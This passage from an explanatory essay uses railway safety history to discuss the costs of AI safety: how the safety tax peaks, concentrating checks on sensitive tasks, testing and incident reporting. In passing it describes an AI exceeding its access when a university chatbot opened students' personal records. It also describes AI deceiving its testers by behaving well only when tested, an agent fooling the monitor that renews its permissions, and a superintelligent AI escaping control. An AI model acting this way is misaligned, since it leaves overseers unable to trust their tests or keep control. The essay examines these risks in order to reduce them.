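Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to look something like the last column. As capability grows, the tax rises to a peak and then falls to a plateau. It starts low because a weak technology can't do much harm. It peaks while people are still working out how to make the technology safe, then settles at the level needed to apply what they have learned.

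He thinks the height of the peak matters most. Developers could easily agree to pay a tax that never exceeds 0.1%, but a tax of 1,000 times capability spending would take very serious coordination. A sudden rise is also harder to manage than a gradual one. Suppose a discovery takes a company in the last column straight from the $10 billion capability level to the $100 billion level. It has spent $1 billion on safety and now needs $50 billion, so for a while nearly all its work should go into safety.

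Railways had both kinds of problem. Interlocking was close to a lasting solution, since once it was installed, a junction needed only upkeep. Freight brakes needed repeated improvement because railroads kept running longer and heavier trains.

In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt guesses that the safety tax for AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. He is concerned with existential disasters, and he thinks systems about as clever as people would struggle to cause one, because they would find it hard to build an independent base of power or secretly run a leading AI lab. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, researchers should have had a lot of practice at aligning it. In between, AI may automate capability research faster than safety research, because a system's abilities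 are easier to score than its safety.

Automation can raise the tax even if the safety problem doesn't change. Suppose a developer needs $10 million of safety work for every $100 million of capability work. If AI cuts the cost of capability research by a factor of ten but only halves the cost of safety research, the same safety work costs $5 million and the same capability work costs $10 million, so the tax rises from 10% to 50%. The tax falls if AI cuts the cost of safety research by the larger factor.

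Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident about where the peak is. But the shape of the curve matters even if he has put it in the wrong place, because the safety tax at one level of capability is a poor guide to the tax at the next. Alignment training could make today's models more useful and still carry a very large safety tax later.

Developers may also run short of time rather than money. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop more capable AI safely, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. On a railway, safety progress corresponds to better brakes and capability restraint to a speed limit. If the safety work required grows faster than researchers can do it, developers need capability restraint however much they are willing to spend.

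Anthropic has accepted a small limit of this kind. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's promise that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic trained such a model every 180 days and made no progress during the wait, this would slow it by about 7%. The actual slowdown should be smaller, because researchers can keep using older models.

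### Spending heavily on a few sensitive tasks

A large safety tax may be affordable if developers pay it only where it matters most. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, points out that a 100-fold safety cost on 0.1% of an AI system's actions adds only about 10% to the total. Companies could use expensive, heavily checked agents for work such as developing frontier AI or moving a major company database, and ordinary agents for everything else. They could also organize work so that few agents ever need dangerous permissions, just as most companies let only a few employees use the bank account.

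The 10% figure holds only if sensitive actions use as much computing, on average, as other actions. If the most sensitive 0.1% of actions are long jobs that use 2% of the computing, a 100-fold extra cost for those actions triples the total bill. That may still be worthwhile for a customer who would lose far more from a mistake.

Developers and regulators have already adopted milder versions of this. Anthropic's newer classifiers run their compute-intensive check only on suspicious conversations, and the 1947 American signalling order applied its strictest requirements only to the fastest lines.

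However, AI developers may not know which tasks are dangerous, whereas railway operators know which lines are fast. Gooen concedes that the plan would fail if risk were spread too widely across tasks, though he doesn't expect this. The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal benchmark test, which a company might not have put among its most sensitive 0.1% of tasks. Suppose a developer correctly identifies tasks that carry 70% of the risk, and its expensive agents remove 95% of the risk from those tasks. Total risk then falls by about two thirds. Better agents could reduce it only slightly further, because the other 30% of the risk lies in tasks they never handle.

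### Testing a brake and testing an AI

The engineers at Newark could test a brake by stopping a train, and their results gave brake makers a clear standard. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that adopting the practices of other engineering fields could make AI safe. A reply, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, observes that almost nobody working on the alignment of very advanced AI talks about writing a specification. Engineers normally start with one, but "does what its users intend" is much harder to specify than a stopping distance.

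A brake also works the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. By contrast, *High-level hopes for AI alignment* warns that a sufficiently capable AI might deceive the people testing it. Volkswagen misled regulators by programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Its engineers did this deliberately, whereas an AI might learn to behave well only in tests without its developers knowing. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

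*Trains, Elevators, and Computer Science* (2010) proposed applying Westinghouse's ideas to computer systems. His automatic brake, which applies itself when a hose breaks, suggests one precaution for AI. An agent's permissions could expire every few minutes unless a monitor renewed them. This would stop the agent if the monitor broke down, but not if the agent had learned to fool the monitor. Stopping the agent may also be unsafe, for example if it is running a power grid.

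### Learning from accidents

Railways improved after accidents, and some people expect AI to do the same. Decker's *AI Alignment is the Default* compares alignment with aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of why aircraft crash. When metal fatigue causes a crash, regulators require inspections to prevent another. Engineers also test aircraft and monitor them for problems before anyone is hurt.

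*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that trial and error could fail with superintelligence. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes and, according to an old story, drove it into a wall. Later inventors could learn from his mistake, but if a comparable mistake let a superintelligent AI escape control, there might be nobody left to correct it. According to the essay, methods that worked on the previous model could fail on the new one. Developers could fix the problem if they had time to tinker with the new model, but it might get past their tests and escape first.

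Several readers objected. One pointed out that developers will train many slightly weaker systems first, and that a new kind of failure at the next step isn't likely just because it's possible. The disagreement is largely about how much each model resembles the last. Developers can learn from failures they survive if the changes between models are small, but they may learn too late if a model is suddenly much more capable.

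Philosophers have also described a case in which safety measures make things worse. Suppose an AI system becomes more powerful over time, is certain to fail eventually, and will do more harm if it is more powerful when it fails. A measure that only delays the first failure then makes that failure more damaging. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but real safety work can also prevent failures altogether, and people can use the extra time to prepare.

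People can learn from minor failures only if somebody records them. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it and kept no official record, because no rule required one. The European Union's reporting duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and they wouldn't cover a harmless near miss like this one. August wants developers to report incidents by a legal deadline and to let independent auditors into their testing environments. Railway companies had less chance to keep their failures private, because train crashes were hard to hide.

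### Shared freight cars and separate AI models

American freight cars travelled in other companies' trains, which gave railroads a strong reason to adopt common equipment. The Master Car Builders Association tried to standardise it, according to the Linda Hall Library. But sharing cars also discouraged any one company from fitting brakes before the others did.

An AI developer doesn't face that delay. If Anthropic makes Claude more reliable, its customers benefit immediately, whatever OpenAI does. This gives AI developers a better reason to invest than the railroads had. But they have less reason to agree on common equipment, since one company's model usually works without any connection to another's. That may change as agents from different companies work together. A company whose agent takes instructions from another company's agent will want to know how that agent behaves, much as a railroad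 needed to know what brakes were on the cars it received.
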